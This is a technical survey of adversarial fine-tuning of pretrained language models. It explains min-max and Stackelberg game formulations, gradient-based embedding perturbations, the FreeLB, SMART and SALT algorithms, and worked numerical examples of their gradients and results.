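# Adversarial training of pretrained language models: game-theoretic formulations and robustness evaluation

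## Fine-tuning, adversarial perturbations and two-player games

Adversarial fine-tuning adapts a pretrained language model to a task while an opponent alters the model's inputs to raise its error. The opponent is usually a short optimisation routine inside the training loop, and the alterations are usually small shifts in the numbers that represent words. Researchers describe the training as a two-player game and use terms from game theory because one side chooses the model's parameters to reduce the error and the other chooses alterations to increase it. They have aimed to improve both accuracy on ordinary text and resistance to text chosen to mislead the model. A method can improve the first without improving the second, and papers on the subject often do not distinguish between the two.

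### Pretraining, fine-tuning and embeddings

A language model is a neural network that maps text to predictions using a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters and denoted $\theta$. Pretraining sets these parameters using huge amounts of unlabelled text, for instance by hiding words and training the network to guess them. BERT, which Google released in 2018, and its close relative RoBERTa were both pretrained this way. Many experiments on adversarial fine-tuning start from one of these models.

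Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model to a specific task. As Jiang, He and colleagues describe it in *SMART* (2019), the usual method is to replace the network's top layer with a new one for the task, such as labelling film reviews positive or negative, and then continue training on labelled examples. Because labelled examples are scarce and the model is enormous (the largest known to Jiang and colleagues had about 11 billion parameters), the fine-tuned model tends to overfit, learning accidental patterns in the training examples and doing worse on new ones. *SMART* perturbs inputs during fine-tuning to reduce this overfitting.

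Training also needs a measure of error that small changes to $\theta$ can reduce. The share of wrong answers is unsuitable because it stays the same unless a change flips an answer. Training therefore minimises a loss, a smooth function that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, explain why this substitution is safe in ordinary training. The loss is an upper bound on the classification error (after rescaling, for the common cross-entropy loss), so pushing the loss towards zero also reduces the error.

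An opponent cannot alter a word by a small amount, as it could the brightness of a pixel. A computer represents each word as a position in a vocabulary list, which can be written as a "one-hot" vector with a 1 in that position and 0 everywhere else, and no small change turns one such vector into another. But the first layer of a language model converts each word or word fragment into an embedding, a list of real numbers that can be shifted by any amount in any direction. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, therefore perturbed the embeddings rather than the words. They also had to fix the embeddings' scale, because training could otherwise have made the vectors so large that a perturbation of fixed length hardly mattered.

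The price of this move is that the shifted vector generally belongs to no word at all, so nobody could type the perturbed sentence.

### The min-max problem

The method began with images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network misclassify it, and found changes too slight for a person to notice. They altered a series of quite different pictures so that the image classifier AlexNet labelled them all "ostrich". They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Other networks, including some trained on different data, also misclassified many of these examples, so the errors were not specific to one training run.

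In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed the effect to neural networks being close to linear. If a linear model has $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, changing every input by at most $\varepsilon$ in the direction that hurts can move the model's score by up to $\varepsilon m n$. Many tiny changes can therefore add up to a large one. Text inputs also have many dimensions. The film reviews that Miyato and colleagues used average 239 words, with 256 numbers per word, so a review of average length has about 61,000 coordinates that can be perturbed.

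The formula that most later work starts from is due to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who traced its form back to the statistician Abraham Wald:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

An opponent attacking the model works on the inner problem, which is to find the perturbation $\delta$ that maximises the loss $L$ for an input $x$ with correct label $y$. The perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ limits the size of $\delta$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages these worst-case losses over the data. Adversarial training works on the outer problem, which is to find the parameters that minimise this average.

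As a two-dimensional example, suppose a text has the embedding $x = (1, 0)$ and the correct label $+1$, and the model is a linear classifier with weights $w = (2, -1)$. The model predicts $+1$ when its score is positive, so its score of $w\cdot x = 2$ gives the correct label. The logistic loss for label $y$ and score $s$ is $\log(1+e^{-ys})$, which here is $\log(1+e^{-2}) = 0.127$.

Now let the opponent shift the embedding by a distance of at most 0.5. The score falls fastest in the direction opposite to $w$, so the worst perturbation is

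$$\delta = -0.5\,\frac{w}{\|w\|} = -0.5\,\frac{(2,-1)}{\sqrt5} \approx (-0.447,\ 0.224).$$

The score drops by $0.5\sqrt5 \approx 1.12$, to 0.88, and the loss rises to 0.346, nearly three times its original value. The answer is still correct, and the opponent would need a radius above $2/\sqrt5 \approx 0.894$ to flip it. A shift of the same length perpendicular to $w$ leaves the score at exactly 2, and most random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to $w$. The effect of a given radius also depends on the norm. If $\varepsilon = 0.5$ limits each coordinate separately (the "max norm"), the opponent can subtract 0.5 from the first coordinate and add 0.5 to the second, which lowers the score to 0.5 and raises the loss to 0.474.

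### Projected gradient ascent

For a linear model one can write the worst perturbation down. For a neural network one has to search for it, and the standard search is projected gradient ascent (many papers write "projected gradient descent", or PGD, for the same procedure with the sign of the loss reversed). In the form that Zhu, Cheng and colleagues give in *FreeLB* (2019) for word embeddings, it goes like this:

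1. Start with $\delta$ at zero or at a small random value.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to $\delta$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
3. Move $\delta$ a fixed distance $\alpha$ in that direction, to $\delta + \alpha\, g/\|g\|$.
4. If $\delta$ is now longer than $\varepsilon$, shrink it back to length $\varepsilon$. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, $K$.

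In the example, with $\alpha = 0.3$ and a start at zero, the first step gives $\delta = (-0.268, 0.134)$ and a loss of 0.235. The second step takes $\delta$ to length 0.6, which is over the limit, so the projection brings it back to $(-0.447, 0.224)$, the worst case found earlier.

In the model's turn, training holds $\delta$ fixed and changes the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed embedding $(0.553, 0.224)$. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 gives weights of about $(2.16, -0.93)$. The worst perturbation of length 0.5 now produces a loss of 0.318, down from 0.346. Adversarial training shrinks the second weight toward zero, which limits how much a perturbation can raise the loss through that coordinate. Ordinary training on this example would leave this weight unchanged because the clean embedding is zero in that coordinate.

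When the model is a deep network, the loss has many separate peaks within the permitted radius, and gradient ascent finds one of them. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the peaks, though far apart, had very similar heights. They took this as evidence that no gradient-based method would do much better, while granting that some isolated higher peak might exist. The search therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a model with a low loss against it may still fail against a better search. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues had used a single step along the sign of the gradient. When Mądry's group trained networks against that one-step attack at a large radius, the networks showed no resistance to the multi-step version.

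Each step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, whereas ordinary training needs one such pass per update. Zhu and colleagues considered the added computation close to prohibitive for a large language model.

### Players, strategies and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs that depend on every player's choice. Matching pennies is about the smallest useful example here. Two players, Even and Odd, each lay down a penny without seeing the other's. Even wins Odd's penny if the faces match, and Odd wins Even's if they differ. Each cell of the payoff table gives Even's payoff first.

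| | Odd plays heads | Odd plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even plays heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Even plays tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

One player's gain is the other's loss, so the payoffs in every cell add up to zero and the game is zero-sum. "Heads" and "tails" are pure strategies, meaning single definite choices. A best response is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the other player. Even's best response to heads is heads, and Odd's is tails. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone.

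Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies. If both players show heads, Odd does better by switching to tails, Even then does better by switching to tails too, Odd then switches back to heads, and the cycle continues. The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over pure strategies. If both players choose heads half the time at random, each has an expected payoff of zero and neither can improve it by changing strategy. A player who uses any other mixture can be exploited. For example, if Odd plays heads 60% of the time, Even can always play heads and win an average of 0.2 pennies a round.

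The order of moves also matters. Even loses every time if it has to show a definite coin first, but if it announces only that it will toss fairly, and tosses afterwards, its opponent learns nothing it can exploit.

Zhong, Chen and Wang (2023), in *MAT*, describe adversarial fine-tuning as a two-player game. One player chooses model parameters from a set $\Theta$, the other chooses perturbations from a set $\Delta$, and the second player's payoff is the model's loss. Standard methods produce one parameter vector and use one perturbation per input at each step, so they are pure-strategy games, which Zhong and colleagues point out may have no equilibrium. They propose letting both players use distributions instead. Matching pennies is an example of a game with no pure-strategy equilibrium, but it does not show whether randomising makes a text classifier more accurate. Whether the game over distributions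 has an equilibrium depends on the conditions of existence theorems.

The order of moves also carries over. In the min-max problem, the model is like the player who shows the coin first, because it commits to $\theta$ before the opponent chooses a best response. The usual algorithm is cruder and alternates between the two sides. Zuo, Liang and colleagues observe in *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* (2021) that the model's update treats the current perturbation as fixed and ignores how the perturbation will change in response. In a Stackelberg game, the first mover, called the leader, takes the follower's reply into account.

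Robey and colleagues object to describing adversarial training as a zero-sum game. The loss is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it helps a player who wants to reduce the error, but raising it need not increase the error. In a ten-class version of their example, the opponent can bring about either of two outputs. In one, the model gives the right class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each; the answer is right and the loss is 2.21. In the other, the right class gets 0.49 and a single rival 0.51; the answer is wrong and the loss is only 0.71. An opponent who maximises the loss picks the first output and so fails to cause an error. This conflict cannot arise with two labels, as in the worked example, because the loss rises exactly when the right label's score falls. For more than two classes, Robey and colleagues give the players different objectives, so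 the game is no longer zero-sum.

### Generalisation and robustness

Generalisation is accuracy on unseen, unaltered inputs, while robustness is accuracy on inputs chosen or altered to cause errors, and is always defined relative to a stated attacker or test set. In image classification, improving robustness can substantially reduce ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' larger network reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. After adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack, a level of robustness they called "still far from satisfactory".

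Accuracy and robustness do not always conflict, even for images. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to cut one network's ordinary test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. With a larger version of the network, they also reduced the error on one-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

In text, adversarial training was first used to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs. Miyato and colleagues pretrained a recurrent network, an older design than BERT, as a language model and then trained it to classify IMDB film reviews. Adversarial training lowered its test error from 7.39% to 6.21%. Random perturbations of the embeddings, comparable in size, gave 7.20%, so most of the gain came from choosing the direction of the perturbation. A variant reached 5.91% with a smoothness penalty, a term that grows with the difference between the model's outputs on the original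 and perturbed inputs. The penalty needs no correct label, so they could also apply it to 50,000 unlabelled reviews.

The trained embeddings give some idea of why this helps. After pretraining, "bad" was the third nearest neighbour of "good", since the two words appear in similar sentences. After adversarial training, it was nineteenth. If a small perturbation can move a word's embedding to that of its opposite, the loss under perturbation stays high, so training pushes the two embeddings apart. The penalty can also reduce accuracy. On very short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, with few labelled examples, the smoothness variant on its own raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suspected that the penalty had outweighed the ordinary loss, making the model's predictions more stable but less accurate.

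They proposed the method "exclusively as a means of regularizing a text classifier", that is, of curbing overfitting, and not as a defence, because the perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer. Research on fine-tuning mostly kept to that aim. Fine-tuning has the overfitting problem that Jiang and colleagues describe, and real adversarial text is hard to produce because, as Zhu and colleagues note, swapping a word or a letter may change a sentence's meaning and make its old label incorrect. Zhu and colleagues explicitly aimed for generalisation rather than security and measured success on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks built from ordinary text. Zuo and colleagues deliberately keep the number of ascent steps small so that the opponent does not become strong enough to reduce accuracy on clean text.

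Zhu and colleagues argue that an opponent who perturbs embeddings is strictly stronger than one who edits text, because it can make changes that no edit could. That holds only if the perturbation radius is large enough to include the edits too. Jiang and colleagues set theirs at $10^{-5}$ per coordinate, which is very unlikely to reach from one word's embedding to another's, so a model can give the same answer everywhere within that radius and still change it when someone replaces "film" with "movie". Later papers still claim robustness. Zhong and colleagues base their claim partly on results on Adversarial NLI, a collection of inference problems that people wrote to fool earlier models. Those problems are hard, but they were fixed before anyone trained the model under test, and no opponent adapts them to that model's weaknesses.

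## Algorithms that search for one worst-case perturbation

FreeLB, SMART and SALT are adversarial fine-tuning algorithms. At each training step, they search for one harmful perturbation of each input and then update one set of parameters, so in Zhong and colleagues' terms they play pure strategies. They differ in how the search affects the update. FreeLB accumulates gradients from every step of the search. SMART penalises changes in the model's output and also limits each update. SALT adds a term for how the perturbation would change if the parameters changed, and its justification comes from game theory.

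### FreeLB: gradients from every step of the search

Standard adversarial training runs the network $K$ times to find a perturbation and once more to update the model. Each of the $K$ runs could also supply the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters at almost no extra cost, because backpropagation (the procedure that computes gradients layer by layer from the output backwards) has already done most of the work. The standard method discards these gradients. Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", to use them. For each small batch of training examples, the algorithm works as follows:

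1. Draw a random starting perturbation $\delta_0$ and set a running total $g$ to zero.
2. Run the network on $x+\delta$ and add $1/K$ of the parameter gradient to $g$.
3. Using the same backward pass, move $\delta$ one ascent step and project it back within the radius.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been $K$ rounds.
5. Update the parameters once, to $\theta - \tau g$, where $\tau$ is the learning rate.

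The accumulated gradient is therefore

$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x+\delta_t,\,y).$$

FreeLB gives the model the same gradient as a batch $K$ times as large, with $K$ differently perturbed copies of each text. It sums the gradients from the random perturbation $\delta_0$ to $\delta_{K-1}$, one step before the end of the search, so it trains the model on weaker perturbations than the standard method does with the same $K$.

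For the linear classifier from the previous section, with weights $(2,-1)$, two ascent steps from zero take the perturbation to $(-0.268, 0.134)$ and then to the worst case, $(-0.447, 0.224)$. The standard method uses only the gradient at the worst case, and with a learning rate of 1 it changes the second weight from $-1$ to about $-0.93$. FreeLB with $K=2$ averages the gradients at zero and at $(-0.268, 0.134)$, and changes that weight only to about $-0.986$. FreeLB needs two passes through the network instead of the standard method's three.

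An earlier algorithm, FreeAT, saves more computation by updating the parameters after every ascent step. Zhu and colleagues object that each perturbation is then out of date, because the search computed it for parameters that have since changed. FreeLB avoids this by keeping the parameters fixed until the search ends. It still makes $K$ passes for each update, so it is "free" only by comparison with standard adversarial training.

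Dropout, a training technique that switches off a random part of the network on each pass, causes a similar mismatch. If the random choice changes between ascent steps, each step attacks a slightly different network. Zhu and colleagues therefore keep the same parts switched off throughout a search, which improved accuracy on all three tasks where they compared the two versions.

A 2,000-step search on RoBERTa models also measured how much an opponent could raise the loss near each test input that every model classified correctly. On CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the median increase was 0.00061 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.00014 after FreeLB. After standard adversarial training it was 0.0128, about twenty times the increase after ordinary fine-tuning. On the other two tasks, standard adversarial training reduced the increase, and FreeLB reduced it further.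 FreeLB thus made the loss flatter around the embeddings of these inputs, but the search used the same kind of perturbation as the training and did not change any words.

### SMART: a penalty for changing the output

FreeLB measures harm by the loss for the correct label. Jiang and colleagues keep that loss for the unaltered input only, and add a smoothness penalty for the altered one:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ell_s\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta)\big)\Big]$$

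Here $f(x;\theta)$ is the list of probabilities the model assigns to the labels, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. For classification, $\ell_s$ is the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence. The ordinary divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_k p_k\log(p_k/q_k)$, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. Its value depends on which distribution comes first, so SMART adds the two orders: $\ell_s(P,Q)=\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$.

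With two labels and a logistic model, this sum equals the change in the probability times the change in the score. The linear classifier above gives the correct label a score of 2 and a probability of 0.881. A perturbation of length 0.5 can lower the score by 1.118, which cuts the probability to 0.707 and gives a penalty of 0.194. The opposite perturbation raises the probability to 0.958 and gives a penalty of 0.086. The loss for the correct label, by contrast, rises from 0.127 to 0.346 under the first perturbation and falls to 0.043 under the second.

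A model that gives every input the same probabilities has a penalty of zero, so minimising the penalty alone cannot train a model to do the task. If the model misclassifies a training example, the penalty also makes the wrong answer more stable, whereas a loss based on the true label pushes the model towards the right one. However, the penalty is less affected by labelling errors. Zuo and colleagues add that a perturbation built with the correct label may "leak" that label into the input, so that the model learns to recognise the perturbation, which is another reason to prefer the penalty.

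*Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) compared the two approaches on images of handwritten digits. Test error was 1.11% with ordinary training, 0.71% with perturbations based on the true label, and 0.64% with a smoothness penalty. The penalty uses the ordinary divergence and treats the model's output on the clean image as a fixed target, or "virtual" label, whereas in SMART the parameters affect both outputs being compared.

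### Why the search needs a random start

Gradient ascent on the penalty cannot start at $\delta=0$, because the clean and perturbed outputs are identical there and the penalty is at its minimum of zero. The gradient of a smooth function is zero at an interior minimum, so the search would never move. The loss for the true label usually has a nonzero gradient at the same point. In the linear example, that gradient is $-0.119\,w$, where $w$ is the weight vector, and it points in the direction of the worst perturbation.

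A tiny random displacement is enough to start the search. Close to zero, the penalty in the example is approximately $0.105\,(w\cdot\delta)^2$. Its gradient is $0.21\,(w\cdot\delta)\,w$, which points along $w$ or $-w$ for any start that is not exactly perpendicular to $w$. In general, the penalty near zero is $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives (the Hessian), and the most damaging direction is the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue. The gradient at a small random vector $d$ is $Hd$, which leans towards that eigenvector. Repeating the calculation from the new direction brings it closer, a procedure called power iteration. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato and colleagues found that one round was enough for good accuracy.

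The random start also determines which side of the input is searched, because $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$ has the same value for $\delta$ and $-\delta$. In the linear example, half of the random starts lead to the penalty of 0.086 and the other half to 0.194. More ascent steps would not help, since the penalty keeps rising to the edge on both sides.

Jiang and colleagues start from random noise with a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$ per coordinate and take a single ascent step. They scale the gradient so that its largest coordinate is 1, multiply it by $10^{-3}$, add it to the perturbation and clip every coordinate to within $\pm10^{-5}$. The step is a hundred times larger than the permitted radius, so a coordinate that starts inside the limits ends up on one of them whenever its gradient is at least 2% of the largest. The result is close to setting each coordinate to $\pm10^{-5}$ according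 to the sign of its gradient.

### SMART's limit on each update

SMART's second component is a Bregman proximal term, which discourages large changes to the model's predictions from one update to the next. In its basic form, the new parameters solve

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\;F(\theta)+\mu\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_s\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,f(x_i;\theta_t)\big),$$

where $F$ is the whole objective above, including the smoothness penalty, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the restraint. The term measures movement in predictions rather than in parameters, so a large parameter change that leaves the outputs on the training texts alone costs nothing. Jiang and colleagues intend it to preserve what the model learned in pretraining.

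Solving this problem exactly would require a full round of training for every update, so in practice each update is a single gradient step. But the basic term has no effect on a single step that starts from $\theta_t$, apart from noise due to dropout, because the divergence between the new and old predictions and its gradient are both zero at $\theta=\theta_t$. The search for $\delta$ cannot start from zero for the same reason.

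The version that Jiang and colleagues use avoids this problem by replacing $\theta_t$ with a running average of past parameters,

$$\tilde\theta_t=(1-\beta)\,\theta_t+\beta\,\tilde\theta_{t-1}.$$

They set $\beta$ to 0.99 for the first tenth of training and to 0.999 afterwards, so the average covers roughly the last hundred updates at first and the last thousand later. The current parameters generally differ from this average, so the proximal term pulls the model's predictions back towards its recent ones. On five GLUE tasks, accuracy fell more when they removed the smoothness penalty than when they removed the proximal term. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) later kept the penalty but dropped the proximal term because it slowed training.

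### SALT: differentiating through the search

SMART and FreeLB both hold the perturbation fixed when they compute the model's gradient. Zuo and colleagues also account for how the perturbation depends on the parameters, in an algorithm they call SALT, for Stackelberg Adversarial Regularization. They describe the model as the leader in a Stackelberg game and the perturbation as the follower. The leader minimises

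$$F(\theta)=L(\theta)+\alpha\,\ell_v\big(\theta,\delta^K(\theta)\big),$$

written here for a single example. $L$ is the ordinary loss, $\ell_v$ is a smoothness penalty and $\alpha$ is its weight. The function $\delta^K(\theta)$ is the perturbation that $K$ steps of projected gradient ascent produce when the parameters are $\theta$. Since $\theta$ affects the penalty both directly and through $\delta^K$, the chain rule gives

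$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}+\alpha\frac{\partial\ell_v}{\partial\theta}}_{\text{leader term}}+\underbrace{\alpha\,\frac{\partial\ell_v}{\partial\delta^K}\,\frac{d\delta^K}{d\theta}}_{\text{interaction term}}.$$

The leader term is the usual gradient with $\delta^K$ held fixed. To find the interaction term, one writes each ascent step as $\delta^k=\delta^{k-1}+\Delta(\delta^{k-1},\theta)$, where $\Delta$ is the movement after projection, and differentiates it:

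$$\frac{d\delta^k}{d\theta}=\frac{d\delta^{k-1}}{d\theta}+\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\delta^{k-1}}\,\frac{d\delta^{k-1}}{d\theta}.$$

The recursion starts from zero because the random perturbation $\delta^0$ does not depend on the parameters. Applying it $K$ times gives $d\delta^K/d\theta$. This technique is called unrolling because it treats the search steps as one long formula.

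Written out in full, $d\delta^K/d\theta$ would be impossibly large. The smaller BERT model has 110 million parameters, and a text of 100 word pieces has 76,800 embedding coordinates, so the matrix would hold more than eight trillion numbers. But the interaction term needs only the product of this matrix with one vector. Take a single ascent step of size $\eta$ that stays within the radius, and let $v$ be the gradient of the penalty with respect to $\delta$ at the end of the step. The interaction term is then approximately

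$$\alpha\eta\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\ell_v(\theta,\delta^0+rv)-\nabla_\theta\ell_v(\theta,\delta^0-rv)}{2r}$$

for a small number $r$. It compares the parameter gradient at two nearby perturbations, which takes two backpropagations and, by Zuo and colleagues' count, one further operation whose cost grows in proportion to the embedding dimension.

The SALT paper concludes that the method adds no significant overhead, which seems to understate the extra computation. Ordinary fine-tuning needs one backward pass per update, and Liu and colleagues count two for a smoothness penalty with one ascent step. SALT's interaction term would bring the total to about four.

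In their 2017 work on virtual adversarial training, Miyato and colleagues deliberately left out the derivative of the perturbation with respect to the model parameters. They wrote that including it took more computation, made the gradient noisier and hurt performance. Zuo and colleagues discuss noise in connection with generative adversarial networks, where unrolling had disappointing results. They argue that unrolling in those networks requires differentiating through updates to an entire network, while SALT only differentiates through updates to a perturbation, which has far fewer dimensions. This does not answer the earlier objection, because the perturbations in virtual adversarial training were low-dimensional too.

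### Does the usual formulation treat the players equally?

Zuo and colleagues argue that the usual min-max formulation gives the model and the opponent the same priority. Because neither has information about the other's strategy, they write, the opponent may produce perturbations so strong that the model fits clean text poorly. SALT's Stackelberg formulation is meant to correct this by giving the model an advantage.

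The model is the leader in the min-max problem because it commits to $\theta$ before the opponent replies. This matches the definition of a Stackelberg game in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019), where the leader acts knowing that the follower will then play a best response. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) applies the same definition to zero-sum adversarial training. An equilibrium is guaranteed there when both strategy sets are compact (closed and bounded, for ordinary vectors) and the payoff is continuous.

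Moving first also gives no advantage in a zero-sum game, as matching pennies illustrates. The leader in SALT is better off only compared with a model that chooses $\theta$ as if the opponent's move were already fixed.

That comparison does apply to the usual algorithm, which holds $\delta$ fixed during the model's update. But if the search has found the exact worst case, holding it fixed gives the correct gradient anyway. This follows from Danskin's theorem, a classical result about functions defined as a maximum. Let

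$$\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,\delta)$$

be the worst-case loss. Suppose that the set $\Delta$ of permitted perturbations is compact, and that the loss and its gradient with respect to $\theta$ are continuous. The theorem gives the slope of $\phi$ in any direction $d$ as

$$\phi'(\theta;d)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta^*(\theta)}d^\top\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta),$$

where $\Delta^*(\theta)$ is the set of worst perturbations at $\theta$. If there is only one, $\delta^*$, the gradient of $\phi$ is simply $\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta^*)$, which is the leader term. Mądry and colleagues cite this theorem to justify training on perturbed inputs as if they were ordinary data.

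The interaction term is zero at the exact maximum. If the worst perturbation lies inside the radius, $\partial L/\partial\delta=0$. If it lies on the boundary of a Euclidean ball, $\partial L/\partial\delta$ points straight outwards, and a small change in $\theta$ can only move the worst perturbation along the boundary. The two directions are perpendicular, so their dot product is zero.

The guarantee weakens when several perturbations are equally bad. Suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and the opponent can produce a loss of either $1+2a+b$ or $1-a+b$. At $a=b=0$ both equal 1. A step against the gradient of the first loss, to $(-0.2,-0.1)$, lowers that loss to 0.5 but raises the other, and therefore the worst case, to 1.1. Lowering $b$ alone would have reduced both. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) discusses this problem for language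 models and credits the argument to Latorre and colleagues. The failure does not arise when the inner problem is a minimisation, because lowering the loss at one minimiser also lowers the minimum. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) proves that in this case the gradient at any one solution gives a descent direction.

The search in adversarial fine-tuning is also far from exact, since SMART takes one ascent step and SALT one or two. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to an approximate maximum, although adversarial training has worked well in practice. According to *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a badly suboptimal perturbation can give a misleading gradient for the model. So if differentiating through the search helps, it must be because the search is inexact.

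### What the interaction term contributes

The effect is easy to calculate for the loss $\theta\delta-\delta^2/2$, where $\theta$ and $\delta$ are single numbers and $\delta$ is unbounded. The exact maximum is at $\delta=\theta$, so the worst-case loss is $\theta^2/2$ and its gradient is $\theta$.

Now suppose the opponent takes one ascent step of size 0.5 from zero. The slope with respect to $\delta$ at zero is $\theta$, so the step reaches $\delta=0.5\theta$. The leader term is the derivative with respect to $\theta$ with $\delta$ held fixed, which is $\delta$, or $0.5\theta$. The interaction term is the slope with respect to $\delta$ at the new point, $\theta-0.5\theta=0.5\theta$, times the rate at which $\delta$ changes with $\theta$, 0.5, which gives $0.25\theta$. The two terms sum to $0.75\theta$, which is closer to the exact gradient than the leader term alone.

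| Ascent steps | Leader term | Leader and interaction terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5θ | 0.75θ |
| 2 | 0.75θ | 0.9375θ |
| 4 | 0.9375θ | 0.9961θ |
| exact maximum | θ | θ |

In this example, including the interaction term has exactly the same effect on the gradient as doubling the number of ascent steps. Ablin, Peyré and Moreau (2020) proved a more general version in *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum*. When the inner problem has a unique solution and the search converges to it smoothly, the unrolled gradient's error is close to the square of the plain gradient's error. For least-squares problems, unrolling $t$ steps gives the same gradient as $2t$ plain steps.

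Their comparison of computation is less favourable to unrolling. Differentiating through the search typically takes two to three times as much computation as the search alone, and usually requires storing every intermediate step in memory. If the search converges at a steady geometric rate, using that computation for more plain steps gives an equal or better gradient. Unrolling is a better use of computation when convergence is slow or the inner search is noisy. All these results describe behaviour after many steps near a well-behaved solution, so they are only a rough guide to one or two steps on a language model.

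The equivalence with extra steps also does not fit well with Zuo and colleagues' reason for keeping $K$ small, which is that a stronger opponent makes the model underfit clean text. If the interaction term mainly brings the gradient closer to that of the exact worst case, it should make the underfitting worse.

The example shows how if we add a clean loss of $(\theta-1)^2/2$, which is lowest at $\theta=1$, to the one-step penalty from above. Training with the leader term alone stops where $\theta-1+0.5\theta=0$, at $\theta=0.667$. Including the interaction term moves the stopping point to 0.571, and using the exact worst case moves it to 0.5. The interaction term therefore worsens the fit to clean data here, raising the clean loss from 0.056 to 0.092.

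A better defence of SALT is that its gradient is exact for an opponent that takes $K$ steps and stops, though only approximate for one that finds the true maximum. In the example, the clean loss and the one-step penalty add up to 0.214 at SALT's stopping point, compared with 0.222 when only the leader term is used. SALT minimises its intended objective, which the usual algorithm does not quite do. Experiments are needed to determine whether a lower value of that objective means better accuracy on new text.

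Some recent work on aligning chat models also uses leaders and followers, with language models in both roles. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), the follower receives the leader's response as part of its input and has a learning rate 2.5 times the leader's, which should help keep it close to a best response. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) has one leader that chooses instructions and several followers that train on them. It only approximates the Stackelberg equilibrium, by alternating training between the leader and the followers.

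### SALT's translation results

Zuo and colleagues tested SALT on language understanding and machine translation. For translation, they trained Transformers, the same general design as BERT, on pairs of translated sentences rather than fine-tuning a pretrained language model. The scores below are in BLEU, which measures the overlap between a model's translation and a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. The first three columns are means over three runs.

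| Method | English–Vietnamese | German–English | French–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.3 | 34.7 | 38.2 | 28.4 |
| Adversarial training with true targets | 31.0 | 34.8 | 38.8 | – |
| FreeAT | 31.0 | 35.2 | 38.6 | 29.0 |
| FreeLB | 31.6 | 35.3 | 38.7 | 29.0 |
| SMART | 31.5 | 35.5 | 38.9 | 29.1 |
| SALT | 32.8 | 36.8 | 39.7 | 29.6 |

SALT scored highest on every dataset, beating the best competing method by 0.8 to 1.3 points on the three smaller datasets (133,000 to 224,000 sentence pairs each) and by 0.5 points on the largest (4.5 million). Zuo and colleagues produced all the competing scores with their own implementations, and had to adapt FreeAT and FreeLB, which were not designed for translation.

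These gains cannot be attributed to the interaction term alone, because SMART, as Zuo and colleagues describe it, differs from SALT in its proximal term as well as in treating the perturbation as fixed. The same problem affects their evidence about underfitting. On two GLUE tasks, SALT reached a lower loss than SMART on both the training and validation data, which they attribute to unrolling. But SMART's proximal term, which holds predictions near their past values, could also slow the fit to the training data. A cleaner test would run SALT's search with the interaction term switched off, and then again with twice as many ascent steps.

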